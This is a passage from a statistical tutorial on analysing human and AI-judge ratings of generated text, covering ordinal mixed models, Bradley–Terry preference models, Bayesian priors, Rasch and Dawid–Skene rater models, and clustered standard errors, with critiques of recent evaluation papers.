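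It is also debatable whether A should be ahead in this example. If the estimand is the average score people give, B is better and the linear analysis is correct.

The strongest claim for using ordinal models on ratings of generated text is that they have more statistical power than linear models. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordinal mixed models to real ratings and used the estimates to simulate comparisons of two systems. They varied the size of the difference, the number of items (50, 100 or 500) and the number of ratings per text (three or ten), running 100 simulated experiments for each combination. The ordinal model had more power throughout, especially for small differences and highly variable ratings. With 50 items it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100.

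That is a surprisingly large gain. In the example with thresholds at −2, −1, 1 and 2, comparing mean scores keeps about 98% of the information the ordinal analysis has for detecting a small difference. If 73% of answers got the top score, comparing means would keep about 89%. Differences between raters and items push more scores towards the ends of the scale, which would increase the loss, but halving the number of items is a much larger reduction than we would expect from these figures.

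The simulations favoured the ordinal model in two ways. Howcroft and Rieser generated the data from ordinal models, so the ordinal analysis was correct by construction. They also took the ordinal model's p-values from the `ordinal` package, which uses the large-sample threshold of 1.96, but tested the linear model with lmerTest, which sets a higher threshold when there are few raters. Their smallest designs had about 12 raters. All the simulated differences were above zero, so the results don't show whether the ordinal model also gives more false positives.

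The gap has been smaller with real ratings. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) asked 216 people, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to rate television captions from 1 to 7. The captions came either from the original broadcast or from speech-recognition software, with and without a delay. Participants rated caption quality and their own understanding of 4,832 clips in total. Thompson and colleagues fitted three linear mixed models, then refitted them as cumulative link models.

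At the 5% level, the two versions gave the same result for 12 of 13 effects. The exception was an interaction between caption source, delay and hearing status, whose adjusted p-value changed from 0.056 to 0.018. The ordinal model gave a larger test statistic for this effect but a smaller one for the other 12, so it had no general advantage in power here.

This was an easy test for the linear model, though, because ten of the 13 effects had p < 0.001 in both versions and almost any analysis would have found them. The quality ratings were also well spread, with under 21% at either end of the scale in every condition. Understanding ratings were more bunched, with up to 37% at the top of the scale, but the conclusions still matched.

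Other recent studies broadly agree. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacious arguments, reports the same conclusions after switching to cumulative link models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), raters scored how well labels written by an AI system or by people fitted a set of concepts. A linear mixed model estimated that the AI system's labels scored 0.47 points higher (interval 0.28 to 0.65). An ordinal model estimated that they had 2.38 times the odds of a higher score (interval 1.23 to 4.01). Both estimates favour the AI system's labels, but the ordinal interval comes fairly close to 1, which would mean no difference.

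The linear model is therefore usually a reasonable approximation when scores are spread over the middle of the scale. The ordinal model is safer when most answers get the top score, and it is better suited to reporting the chance of each score. According to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), researchers in human–computer interaction neglect these models partly because they are hard to interpret. A table of predicted percentages, like the one above, is easier to read than a coefficient on a latent scale.

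### Rater slopes in ordinal models

Leaving out the rater slopes is a more serious mistake than treating scores as evenly spaced, and an ordinal model doesn't correct it. Thompson and colleagues used only random intercepts in both versions, so neither allows for differences in how much participants mind a delay, beyond those explained by hearing status.

An early ordinal analysis that did include the slopes came from DeepMind. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a system to write statements that small groups with differing political opinions could accept. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the ordinal model had the form

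`rating ~ system + (1 + system | participant) + (1 + system | question)`

The full system generated 16 candidate statements and used predicted agreement to select one. Its estimated advantage over a version without this selection step was 0.12 (standard error 0.047, p = 0.011), an odds ratio of only 1.13. Fine-tuning mattered more, with an advantage of 0.40 over a system that was only given examples in its prompt.

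Bakker and colleagues also reported win rates based on each group's average rating, which can make a small effect look bigger. If ties count as half a win, a system with a latent advantage of 0.12 would win about 52% of comparisons between two single ratings. On group averages, the full system beat the version without selection roughly 59% of the time. Averaging over several people reduces noise, so the better system wins more often even though no individual's preference is any stronger.

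Researchers can also fit an ordinal model to the difference between each rater's scores for two systems. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) had 150 people rate answers from therapists and AI systems, and modelled the differences with a random intercept for each participant. This intercept captures the rater's preference, which would require a random slope in a model of the raw scores. But subtraction brings back the assumption that scores are evenly spaced, since 5 minus 4 and 2 minus 1 both count as 1.

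Wang and colleagues also recruited 23 licensed therapists as raters, but considered them too few for this model and its many background variables. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. This was sensible because each therapist supplied only one difference per AI system on each survey question, so no one's preference counted more than once in a test.

### Yes-or-no labels

A cumulative link model with a single threshold is a logistic mixed model:

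$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(y_{ijs} = 1) = \mu + u_j + v_i + (\delta + b_j + a_i)\,x_s$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is its log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, so $\delta$ is the difference between the systems in log-odds and $e^\delta$ is the odds ratio. The `glmer` function in lme4 fits this model to all the raters' individual labels, so the researcher doesn't need a majority vote or a tie-breaking rule.

The result for an average rater differs from the average over all raters. Suppose an average rater would call 11.9% of system A's outputs harmful and 4.7% of system B's (log-odds of −2 and −3). If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, strict raters object to many more outputs than the average rater, while lenient raters' shares can't fall below zero. Averaged over all raters, the shares are therefore higher, at about 19% and 10%, and the odds ratio is 2.2, compared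 with 2.7 for the average rater.

A researcher who wants to know how often people in general would object should therefore average the model's predictions over the distribution of raters. The percentages for the average rater describe only that rater and would understate the harm rate of both systems. The same applies to percentages from a cumulative link model.

A label such as "harmful" may be so rare that no rater applies it to any of B's outputs. The estimated difference in log-odds is then infinite, and the software may report a huge estimate with a meaningless standard error.

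### Choices between two outputs

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength $\lambda$. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{e^{\lambda_A}}{e^{\lambda_A} + e^{\lambda_B}} = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)$$

Only differences between strengths matter, so the researcher fixes one of them at zero. If A is 0.5 stronger than B, raters prefer A 62% of the time. If B is also 0.5 stronger than C, the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 73% of the time, even if no one has compared A and C directly.

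To include ties, we can treat "B better", "tie" and "A better" as three ordered outcomes, with thresholds at $-\tau$ and $\tau$:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\lambda_A - \lambda_B - \tau), \qquad P(\text{B preferred}) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\lambda_B - \lambda_A - \tau)$$

The remaining probability is the probability of a tie. With a difference of 0.5 and $\tau = 0.4$, raters choose A 52.5% of the time, choose B 28.9% of the time and call a tie 18.6% of the time. Adding more thresholds would extend the model to a five-point preference scale.

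The basic model treats all votes as independent, so 300 votes from three people cause the same false positives as a pooled t-test. With rater and item effects, and A shown first, it becomes

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{A preferred}) = (\lambda_A - \lambda_B) + (b_{jA} - b_{jB}) + (a_{iA} - a_{iB}) + \gamma_j$$

Severity cancels out, as it does in a paired difference. The $b$ and $a$ terms are the usual rater-by-system and item-by-system effects. The last term, $\gamma_j$, is rater $j$'s tendency to choose whichever output comes first.

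Dubois and colleagues include a tendency of this kind in their model of preferences, along with each rater's liking for longer outputs. But adjusting for length changes the estimand. The model then estimates which system people would prefer if the two answers were equally long. A system that writes longer answers because they are more complete may lose credit for that completeness.

Bradley–Terry assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if raters tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they also tend to prefer A to C. Dubois and colleagues avoid this assumption by estimating a separate probability for each pair of systems. This takes more data because eight systems require 28 probabilities, compared with seven free strength parameters in Bradley–Terry.

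The totals can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The basic Bradley–Terry model would give all three systems the same score, which hides the disagreement, while a separate ranking for each rater would show it.

### Bayesian versions

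All of these models have Bayesian versions, in which every unknown has a prior. As with the linear model, a Bayesian analysis doesn't depend on a single estimate of $\sigma_b$. Priors also keep estimates finite when a label is very rare. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting the ordinal versions in R.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) is a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for this kind of analysis. Its models use partial pooling, another name for the shrinkage described earlier. In one example, a system correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, because most questions were about reasoning. The HiBayES estimate was midway between the accuracies for the two domains, with a wide interval that reflected how much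 they differed.

That example has no human raters, but raters could take the place of domains. Luettgau and colleagues recommend such models for small data sets, including those with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. With few raters, though, the choice of prior matters. The table shows how much it matters in the earlier example of three raters and 100 prompts, where A led by 0.3 points and the estimate of $\sigma_b$ was 0.2. The calculations assume the other variances are known.

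| Prior for $\sigma_b$, in points | Median of the prior | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.07 | 99% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 92% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.00 | 89% |

With 30 raters and the same estimates, all three priors would give over 99.9%. With three raters, the narrowest prior assumes that they barely differ. HiBayES uses a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, on the log-odds scale, for how much systems and domains vary. Data from thousands of questions can outweigh that prior, but data from three raters can't, so it isn't a safe default for raters. The standard deviations in Card and colleagues' data sets, roughly 0.1 to 0.7 points on a 1–5 scale, would be a better guide and are closest to the middle row.

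### Human raters and AI judges in one model

Dubois and colleagues, also at the UK AI Security Institute, use Bayesian models to check automatic judges during an evaluation. In their simplest comparison of two systems, a person and an AI judge both score the answers from 1 to 10, and the model is

$$\eta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{\text{grader}} + \beta_2 x_{\text{system}}$$

where $x_{\text{grader}}$ is +1 for the AI judge and −1 for the person, and $x_{\text{system}}$ is +1 for A and −1 for B. The difference between the judge and the person is therefore $2\beta_1$, and the difference between the systems is $2\beta_2$. In the simulated data, A was better than B and the judge was harsher than the person. One analysis estimates both differences, so the researcher doesn't need a separate validation study.

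A harsh grader can still rank the systems correctly. Dubois and colleagues add a term for each combination of grader and system to find out whether a grader favours one system. In another simulation, an AI grader tended to score answers from its own model family higher than answers from another family, although the intervals overlapped.

With several graders of each kind, the model draws people's severities from one distribution and AI judges' from another. It can then estimate the average difference in severity between people and AI judges, and how far each grader departs from their group's average. But this version omits grader-by-system effects, which a researcher would need to add, as in a linear model, to claim that people in general prefer A.

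The same approach can help explain low agreement. In one simulation where Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated severity, generated new scores from the model and recalculated alpha. It rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from differences in severity between graders. All these examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how biased real AI judges are.

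Bayesian models can also provide evidence that two systems are equally good, which a non-significant p-value can't. Luettgau and colleagues treat systems as equivalent when one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky with few raters, because wide intervals such as 40–90% and 45–85% would satisfy it even though the true rates could be far apart. Dubois and colleagues describe a stricter approach for comparing graders, which also works for systems. The researcher decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example those between −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds. The researcher then calls the systems equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within that range, which would rarely happen with three raters.

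## Models that estimate each rater's severity and error rates

A mixed-effects model treats raters as draws from a population and mainly estimates how much they vary. Rater models estimate how each rater behaves and adjust the ratings accordingly. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, corrects for how harshly each rater scores on a graded scale. The Dawid–Skene model, first proposed for errors in patient records, corrects for wrong labels, so it only makes sense for questions with a right answer.

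### The many-facet Rasch model

Suppose rater $j$ scores output $n$ on criterion $q$, such as coherence. The model compares the chance of each score $k$ with the chance of the score just below it:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nqjk}}{P_{nqj(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \beta_q - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output. (In the ordinal model above, $\theta$ stood for thresholds.)
- $\beta_q$ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion.
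- $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity.
- $\tau_{jk}$ is the rater's threshold between scores $k-1$ and $k$. Simpler versions give all raters the same thresholds.

All four are in log-odds, so making a rater one unit harsher changes the scores exactly as much as making the output one unit worse. Take an output of quality 1, a criterion of average difficulty and a scale from 1 to 4:

| Rater | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Mean |
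|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (severity 0, thresholds −1, 0, 1) | 2.1% | 15.2% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 3.22 |
| Severe (severity 1, same thresholds) | 13.4% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 2.50 |
| Keeps to the middle (severity 0, thresholds −3, 0, 3) | 0.4% | 24.4% | 66.2% | 9.0% | 2.84 |

The model estimates quality from the scores while adjusting for each rater's severity. It therefore gives the same quality estimate for an average of 2.50 from the severe rater as for 3.22 from the rater of average severity. The third rater's habit of favouring the middle of the scale is called centrality, and it appears in the estimates as widely spaced thresholds.

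This correction matters when different raters judged different outputs. If every rater judged every output (a complete crossed design), the model ranks the outputs in the same order as their raw total scores, because every rater's score counts equally. System averages can shift a little, because the log-odds scale stretches both ends of the score range. The formula also has no rater-by-system effect, so it does not address the paired t-test's false positives.

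The Rasch model changes how we should read low agreement. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, scored 50,070 social media comments on a scale from supportive to genocidal. The 11,143 raters each answered ten questions about 26 comments. Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters need to be consistent with themselves but don't need to agree with each other, because a harsh and a lenient rater ought to give different answers about the same comment.

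Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) relied on this argument in *VETSCORE*, where three veterinary experts rated, from 1 to 5, how much harm each of 4,068 claims in AI answers could do if it were wrong. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.467. The fitted thresholds differed a lot between experts but were nearly all in the right order, so Kartáč and colleagues concluded that each expert used the scale consistently but differently from the others. They then replaced each claim's three scores with the score expected from a rater with average thresholds.

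Well-ordered thresholds are fairly weak evidence of consistency, though, and a lot of disagreement can remain after the correction. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries. Its predictions still had a root-mean-square error of 0.89 points on a five-point scale. Part of this error arises because the model gives each summary a single quality value for all four criteria, so it can't describe a summary that reads well but gets the facts wrong.

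### A re-ranking of OpenAI's summarisation systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had published from an early study of training on human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 "policies": 17 AI systems or settings, the human-written reference summaries, and the first three sentences of each article. The paper reports 639 summaries in one passage but 639 articles in another.

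At least two people had rated 371 of the summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient that, like alpha with squared differences, gives large disagreements more weight. Kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. On accuracy, two raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, but most raters gave so many 7s that they would often have matched by chance.

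Most of the severity estimates were near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were lenient towards nearly every system, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish single out this rater for closer review. Profiles like these are more useful for managing raters than an agreement coefficient, which doesn't identify individual raters.

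The adjusted rankings are harder to interpret. Among the AI systems, T5 had the highest raw average, followed by a system trained on the newspapers' own summaries and then a 6.7-billion-parameter system trained on human feedback. After the Rasch adjustment, the 6.7-billion-parameter system and a smaller one trained on human feedback ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

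But they fitted a separate model for each of the 19 policies, which can't correct for one system having harsher raters than another. Scores depend only on the difference between quality and severity, so adding 1 to every summary's quality and every rater's severity leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Each model therefore needs an arbitrary zero point, such as an average severity of zero. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but B's raters are all harsh. A joint model can estimate their harshness from their ratings of other systems' outputs. A separate model for B sets their average severity to zero, so their harshness lowers B's estimated quality.

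Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with policy as an additional facet, but "identification issues" made it impossible to estimate, probably because each summary belongs to only one policy. If every summary has its own freely estimated quality, raising a policy's effect by 1 and lowering the quality of all its summaries by 1 gives identical predictions. Fitting one model to all the summaries without a policy term would avoid this problem and put the summaries on a common scale. The researcher could then average the quality estimates for each policy.

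Two other details make severity an unlikely explanation for the new ranking. Most raters judged all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's scores by about the same amount. The 6.7-billion-parameter system had also already overtaken the second-placed system in an intermediate analysis with no rater terms. The results are, as the paper says, a proof of concept, and they don't show that the raw averages picked the wrong system.

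### Human and AI raters on one scale

Separately fitted scales must be linked before they can be compared. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, created such a link by having nine AI systems answer Kennedy and colleagues' ten questions about the same comments. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and let only the thresholds and the AI raters' severities (their reluctance to call a comment hateful) vary.

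All nine AI raters, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. The comparison used 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, so its human side is unusually reliable. Across a wider set of 33 AI systems, more capable systems tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52), and so closer to the typical person.

A single severity estimate per rater was too simple. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of AI rater and question, 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. All nine AI raters applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but they were mostly more reluctant than predicted to find that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Severity also depended on which group a comment attacked, and 82 of the 126 combinations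 of AI rater and target group were significant. Asking the questions in reverse order significantly raised the threshold that four of the AI raters applied.

Correcting an AI judge by a constant amount would leave all of these differences in place. The same is true of human raters, since someone who is harsh about style and lenient about facts may have an average severity of zero and still favour one system.

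### The Dawid–Skene model

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every output has one true but unobserved class, such as harmful or harmless. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater will assign each label to an output of each true class. One rater might label 90% of harmful outputs harmful, but also 20% of harmless ones. The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true class.

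Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated each rater's error rates and the true classes together. Their method uses expectation–maximization, which alternates between calculating the probable classes from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those classes. Researchers often start it from the majority labels.

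**E-step.** Treat the current error rates as correct, and calculate the probability that output $n$ belongs to class $c$:

$$\gamma_{nc} = \frac{\mu_c \prod_r \pi_r[c, y_{nr}]}{\sum_{c'} \mu_{c'} \prod_r \pi_r[c', y_{nr}]}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the share of all outputs in class $c$, $y_{nr}$ is the label rater $r$ gave, and $\pi_r[c, y_{nr}]$ is the probability that this rater gives that label to an output of class $c$.

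**M-step.** Treat those probabilities as correct, and re-estimate the error rates. The new $\mu_c$ is the average of $\gamma_{nc}$ over all outputs. The new confusion matrix is

$$\pi_r[c, o] = \frac{\sum_{n:\,y_{nr}=o} \gamma_{nc}}{\sum_n \gamma_{nc}}$$

where both sums cover only the outputs that rater $r$ labelled. This is an ordinary error count, except that an output with a 70% chance of being harmful counts as 0.7 of a harmful output. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

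Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, whichever class is true, and half of all outputs are harmful. The first rater calls an output harmful and the other two call it harmless. The odds that it is harmful are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

so the outvoted rater's label has a probability of 80%. It would take six raters of 60% accuracy, all agreeing, to tip the balance against the first. A majority vote of these three people is right 79% of the time, which is worse than asking the first rater alone.

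The probability that an output is harmful also depends on how common harmful outputs are. If only 5% of outputs are harmful, the same three labels give odds of 0.21, or a probability of 17%.

The algorithm has to discover who the good rater is from the pattern of disagreement alone. On average, 1,000 outputs would split like this:

| Pattern | Outputs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 340 |
| Rater 1 outvoted | 180 |
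| Rater 2 outvoted | 240 |
| Rater 3 outvoted | 240 |

Rater 1 agrees with the majority label 82% of the time, and the others each agree with it 76% of the time. The first E-step uses these rates as the raters' accuracies, so when the others outvote rater 1, it gives rater 1's label only a 31% chance of being correct. The next M-step lowers the accuracy estimates to 78% and 70%, and the gap between them keeps widening towards the true 90% and 60%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and with these numbers it takes hundreds of rounds to get close to the true values.

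The algorithm needs enough data to identify the best rater reliably. Rater 1 agrees with each of the others on 58% of outputs, and the others agree with each other on 52%. This gap of six percentage points is the only evidence that rater 1 is better. With 100 outputs, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so a study of the usual size could easily pick the wrong rater. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would fit the table exactly as well as the true ones. Starting from the majority labels steers the algorithm towards the solution in which raters are usually right, which is an assumption.

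The Dawid–Skene model clearly outperforms majority voting when its assumptions hold and data are plentiful. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with 1,500 items and 12 raters, two of whom were usually wrong. With five labels per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. Replacing the two bad raters with mediocre ones cut the advantage to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters made different errors on the two classes, because majority voting can't account for that difference.

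Ratings of quality often have no true classes to recover. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a rival way to combine AI judges' scores, points out that the Dawid–Skene model is wrong when quality is continuous, and derives a lower bound on its error in that case. Dawid–Skene is then not guaranteed to beat a plain average, however many outputs are rated. If the estimand is the share of people who object to an output, there is also no rater error to correct.

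### Graded credit and stable rankings

*STABLEVAL* adapts the Dawid–Skene model from labelling data to comparing systems. It uses the same confusion matrices but doesn't settle on one class per output. Each output gets its expected credit:

$$\text{credit}(n) = \sum_c \gamma_{nc}\, v(c)$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a class, for example 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. A system's score is the average credit of its outputs. If the three raters above judge whether an answer is correct, and only the first says yes, the methods give very different credit:

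| Method | Credit |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 |
| Plain average of the labels | 0.33 |
| STABLEVAL | 0.80 |
| Dawid–Skene, most probable class | 1 |

The stated aim is a stable ranking, one that changes little when some raters are left out. The researchers tested this on four data sets: preferences between chatbot answers (MT-Bench), abuse in conversations with two chatbots (ConvAbuse), factual support for sentences in summaries (QAGS) and the quality of medical summaries (MSLR). The last three columns show the average standard deviation of a system's rank across random subsets of raters.

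| Data set | Systems | Raters | Outputs | Unanimous | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6 | 65 | 960 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse | 2 | 8 | 2,894 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | 2 | 169 | 953 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR | 6 | 2 | 39 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Only MT-Bench favours STABLEVAL. ConvAbuse and QAGS each compare two systems that are so far apart that any sensible method would rank them the same way every time. On MSLR, STABLEVAL was the least stable of the three methods. With two raters and three classes, the model has 14 unknowns but the data provide only eight independent frequencies, so the estimates must also rely on the priors.

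The MT-Bench result is not very strong either. The analysis used ten repetitions, and on the full data STABLEVAL ranked the six systems in the same order as voting. The labels are also odd, because MT-Bench raters choose the better of two answers, and the researchers relabelled a win as correct, a tie as partly correct and a loss as incorrect. An answer that beats a weak opponent and loses to a strong one then counts as both correct and incorrect, even if every rater agrees about both comparisons, so some of the apparent disagreement in this data set probably comes from differences between opponents.

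The baselines were majority voting and Dawid–Skene with one class per output. They did not include a plain average, which is a serious omission because a plain average also avoids the sudden jumps of a vote and needs no confusion matrices. Without it, the experiments can't separate the benefit of weighting raters from the benefit of not voting.

In simulations with known true scores, Dawid–Skene had the smallest error in every setting. When 40% of raters were adversarial, STABLEVAL had a lower mean squared error than majority voting (0.0055 against 0.0084). But with the usual three labels per output, STABLEVAL's error was higher than voting's (0.0057 against 0.0048).

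The first of the paper's two theoretical results is that majority voting is unstable whenever a single vote decides at least one output. QAGS contradicts this as worded, because three people labelled each sentence yes or no and split 2–1 on about a third of the sentences, yet the ranking by majority vote never changed. The proof sketch adds the missing condition that the gaps between systems' scores are small enough for a flipped label to change the ranking. When gaps are that small, leaving out raters can also reorder systems under a plain average or STABLEVAL.

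The second result guarantees that STABLEVAL's ranking becomes perfectly stable as the number of outputs grows, provided that the model is correct and identifiable and no two systems tie. This is not surprising, because if every output has one true class and we know every rater's error rates, any adequate subset of raters recovers the same classes. But assuming that the model is correct rules out rater-by-system effects, in which raters differ in which system they prefer. With such effects, different subsets of raters would settle on different scores, however many outputs they judged.

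STABLEVAL computes its confidence intervals by resampling the outputs with the credits held fixed. The intervals therefore leave out uncertainty in the confusion matrices and, like the per-item t-test, the chance involved in who was on the panel. A stable ranking can also be inaccurate, since a method that ignored the ratings entirely could produce the same ranking every time.

### Whether a coherent minority looks unreliable

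Models that estimate reliability from agreement can count dissent as error. Suppose 80% of raters share one view of what counts as harmful and 20% share another, and the two views conflict on 30% of outputs. Each rater applies their own group's view correctly 90% of the time. If the Dawid–Skene model takes the majority view as the truth, it will estimate the majority's accuracy at 90% and the minority's at $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%$, although both groups are equally careful.

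The effect on the labels can be worse than in a vote. Suppose three minority raters and one majority rater judge a contested output, and each follows their group's view. The odds in favour of the majority rater's label are $9/1.94^3 = 1.23$, so the model gives that label a probability of 55% even though three of the four raters chose the other one.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested the objection in *NUTMEG* with 150 simulated raters, split 80 to 20 into two groups, who labelled 500 items with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and a related model called MACE kept recovering the majority's labels but recovered fewer of the minority's. This is nearly true by definition, because a method that returns one label per item can't match both groups when they disagree.

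The reliability estimates are more informative. MACE's estimates of how careful each rater was had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for Ivey and colleagues' model, which gives each group its own true label. This supports the objection, because it shows that ignoring the groups makes it harder to tell careful raters from careless ones. However, the correlations were similar for majority and minority raters, and a correlation within a group can't show whether the whole group was marked down, which is the part of the objection that matters most to a minority.

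A model can estimate a separate truth for each group only if the analyst knows who belongs to which group and has enough ratings from each. With five labels per item, this approach recovered 92% of the views of a 30% minority, but even 15 labels per item were not enough for a 10% minority. On real ratings, it helped to predict how groups judged politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

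The Rasch model is less exposed to the objection because it doesn't weight raters by how well they agree with others, so a minority that is only harsher keeps its full influence. The risk comes afterwards, when researchers remove raters whose scores the model predicts badly, as Kennedy and colleagues did. This can exclude people who rank outputs by a different but coherent standard along with people who click at random, because the model predicts both badly.

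For some questions, the split among raters is itself the result. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, gives the example of 100 people splitting 62, 25 and 13 across three labels. Kohli notes that raw counts keep this information, but models that assume a single true label lose it.

A researcher who still wants to use Dawid–Skene can check whether the raters it estimates to be inaccurate agree with each other more often than independent errors would predict. In the example, two raters with independent errors and 66% accuracy should give the same label 55% of the time, but two members of the minority would agree 82% of the time. Careless raters would not show this extra agreement, so a large gap is a reason to stop treating the minority's labels as mistakes.

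## Resampling and other methods that need no full model

A researcher who only wants a valid standard error for the difference between two systems can use one of several simpler methods that allow for raters' preferences without modelling how each rating arises. These methods start from the rating differences $d_{ij}$ (a rater's score for system A minus their score for system B), and each needs either a particular study layout or a reasonable number of raters.

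### Averaging within blocks

In Steen and Markert's layout of 20 blocks, each block has 15 differences between any two systems, one for each combination of its three raters and five documents. A researcher can average these differences within each block and run an ordinary t-test or randomization test on the 20 averages. No two blocks share a rater or a document, so the averages are independent, as both tests require.

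With the variances from the worked example ($\sigma^2_a = 0.5$, $\sigma^2_b = 0.04$, $\sigma^2_e = 1.5$), one block average has a variance of 0.5/5 + 0.04/3 + 1.5/15 = 0.213. Dividing by 20 gives 0.0107, which is the true variance of the overall mean with 60 raters and 100 documents in this layout. The researcher doesn't need to know the three variances, because the spread of the block averages reflects all three in the right proportions.

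As Steen and Markert point out, crowdsourced studies that let people rate as many outputs as they like are unlikely to produce separate blocks. A fully crossed study is a single block, which leaves nothing to test. In a nested study each rater is a block, so the method becomes a t-test on one average per rater.

It also needs enough blocks. With five blocks, there are only 32 ways to swap the systems, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a randomization test is 2/32 = 0.0625, even if A wins every block by a wide margin. In Steen and Markert's simulations, having few raters reduced the power of block averaging more than that of a mixed-effects model, but with plenty of blocks, block averaging lost no power.

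### Standard errors clustered by rater and item

Economists often have data that overlap in two ways, such as earnings grouped by both state and year. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, proposed a standard error for this situation, which carries over directly to raters and items:

$$\hat V = \hat V_{\text{rater}} + \hat V_{\text{item}} - \hat V_{\text{both}}$$

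Let $r_{ij} = d_{ij} - \bar d$ be how far each difference is from the overall mean, and let $n$ be the number of differences. Then

$$\hat V_{\text{rater}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_j \Big(\sum_i r_{ij}\Big)^2, \qquad \hat V_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \Big(\sum_j r_{ij}\Big)^2, \qquad \hat V_{\text{both}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2$$

The rater term adds up each rater's deviations before squaring, so a rater who consistently prefers A contributes a large amount. The item term does the same for items. Both terms include the square of each individual deviation, so the third term subtracts the duplicate.

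These sums are too small when there are few groups. Cameron and colleagues therefore multiply each term by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of raters, items or rater–item pairs. In a complete crossed table, the three corrected terms are the squared standard errors of three familiar t-tests: one difference per rater, one difference per item, and all differences pooled. For the invented table of three raters and four items, that gives $0.433^2 + 0.25^2 - 0.25^2 = 0.1875$, so the standard error is 0.43. The mixed-effects model gave 0.48. (Clark's min F′ adds the same first two terms but subtracts nothing.)

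The theory behind the formula assumes many raters and many items. Cameron and colleagues simulated regressions with 10 to 100 groups in each dimension. With 100 by 100 groups, the false positive rate was close to 5%. With 10 by 10, it was 12.6% for one of the coefficients, even though they had raised the threshold for significance by using a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the smaller number of groups minus one.

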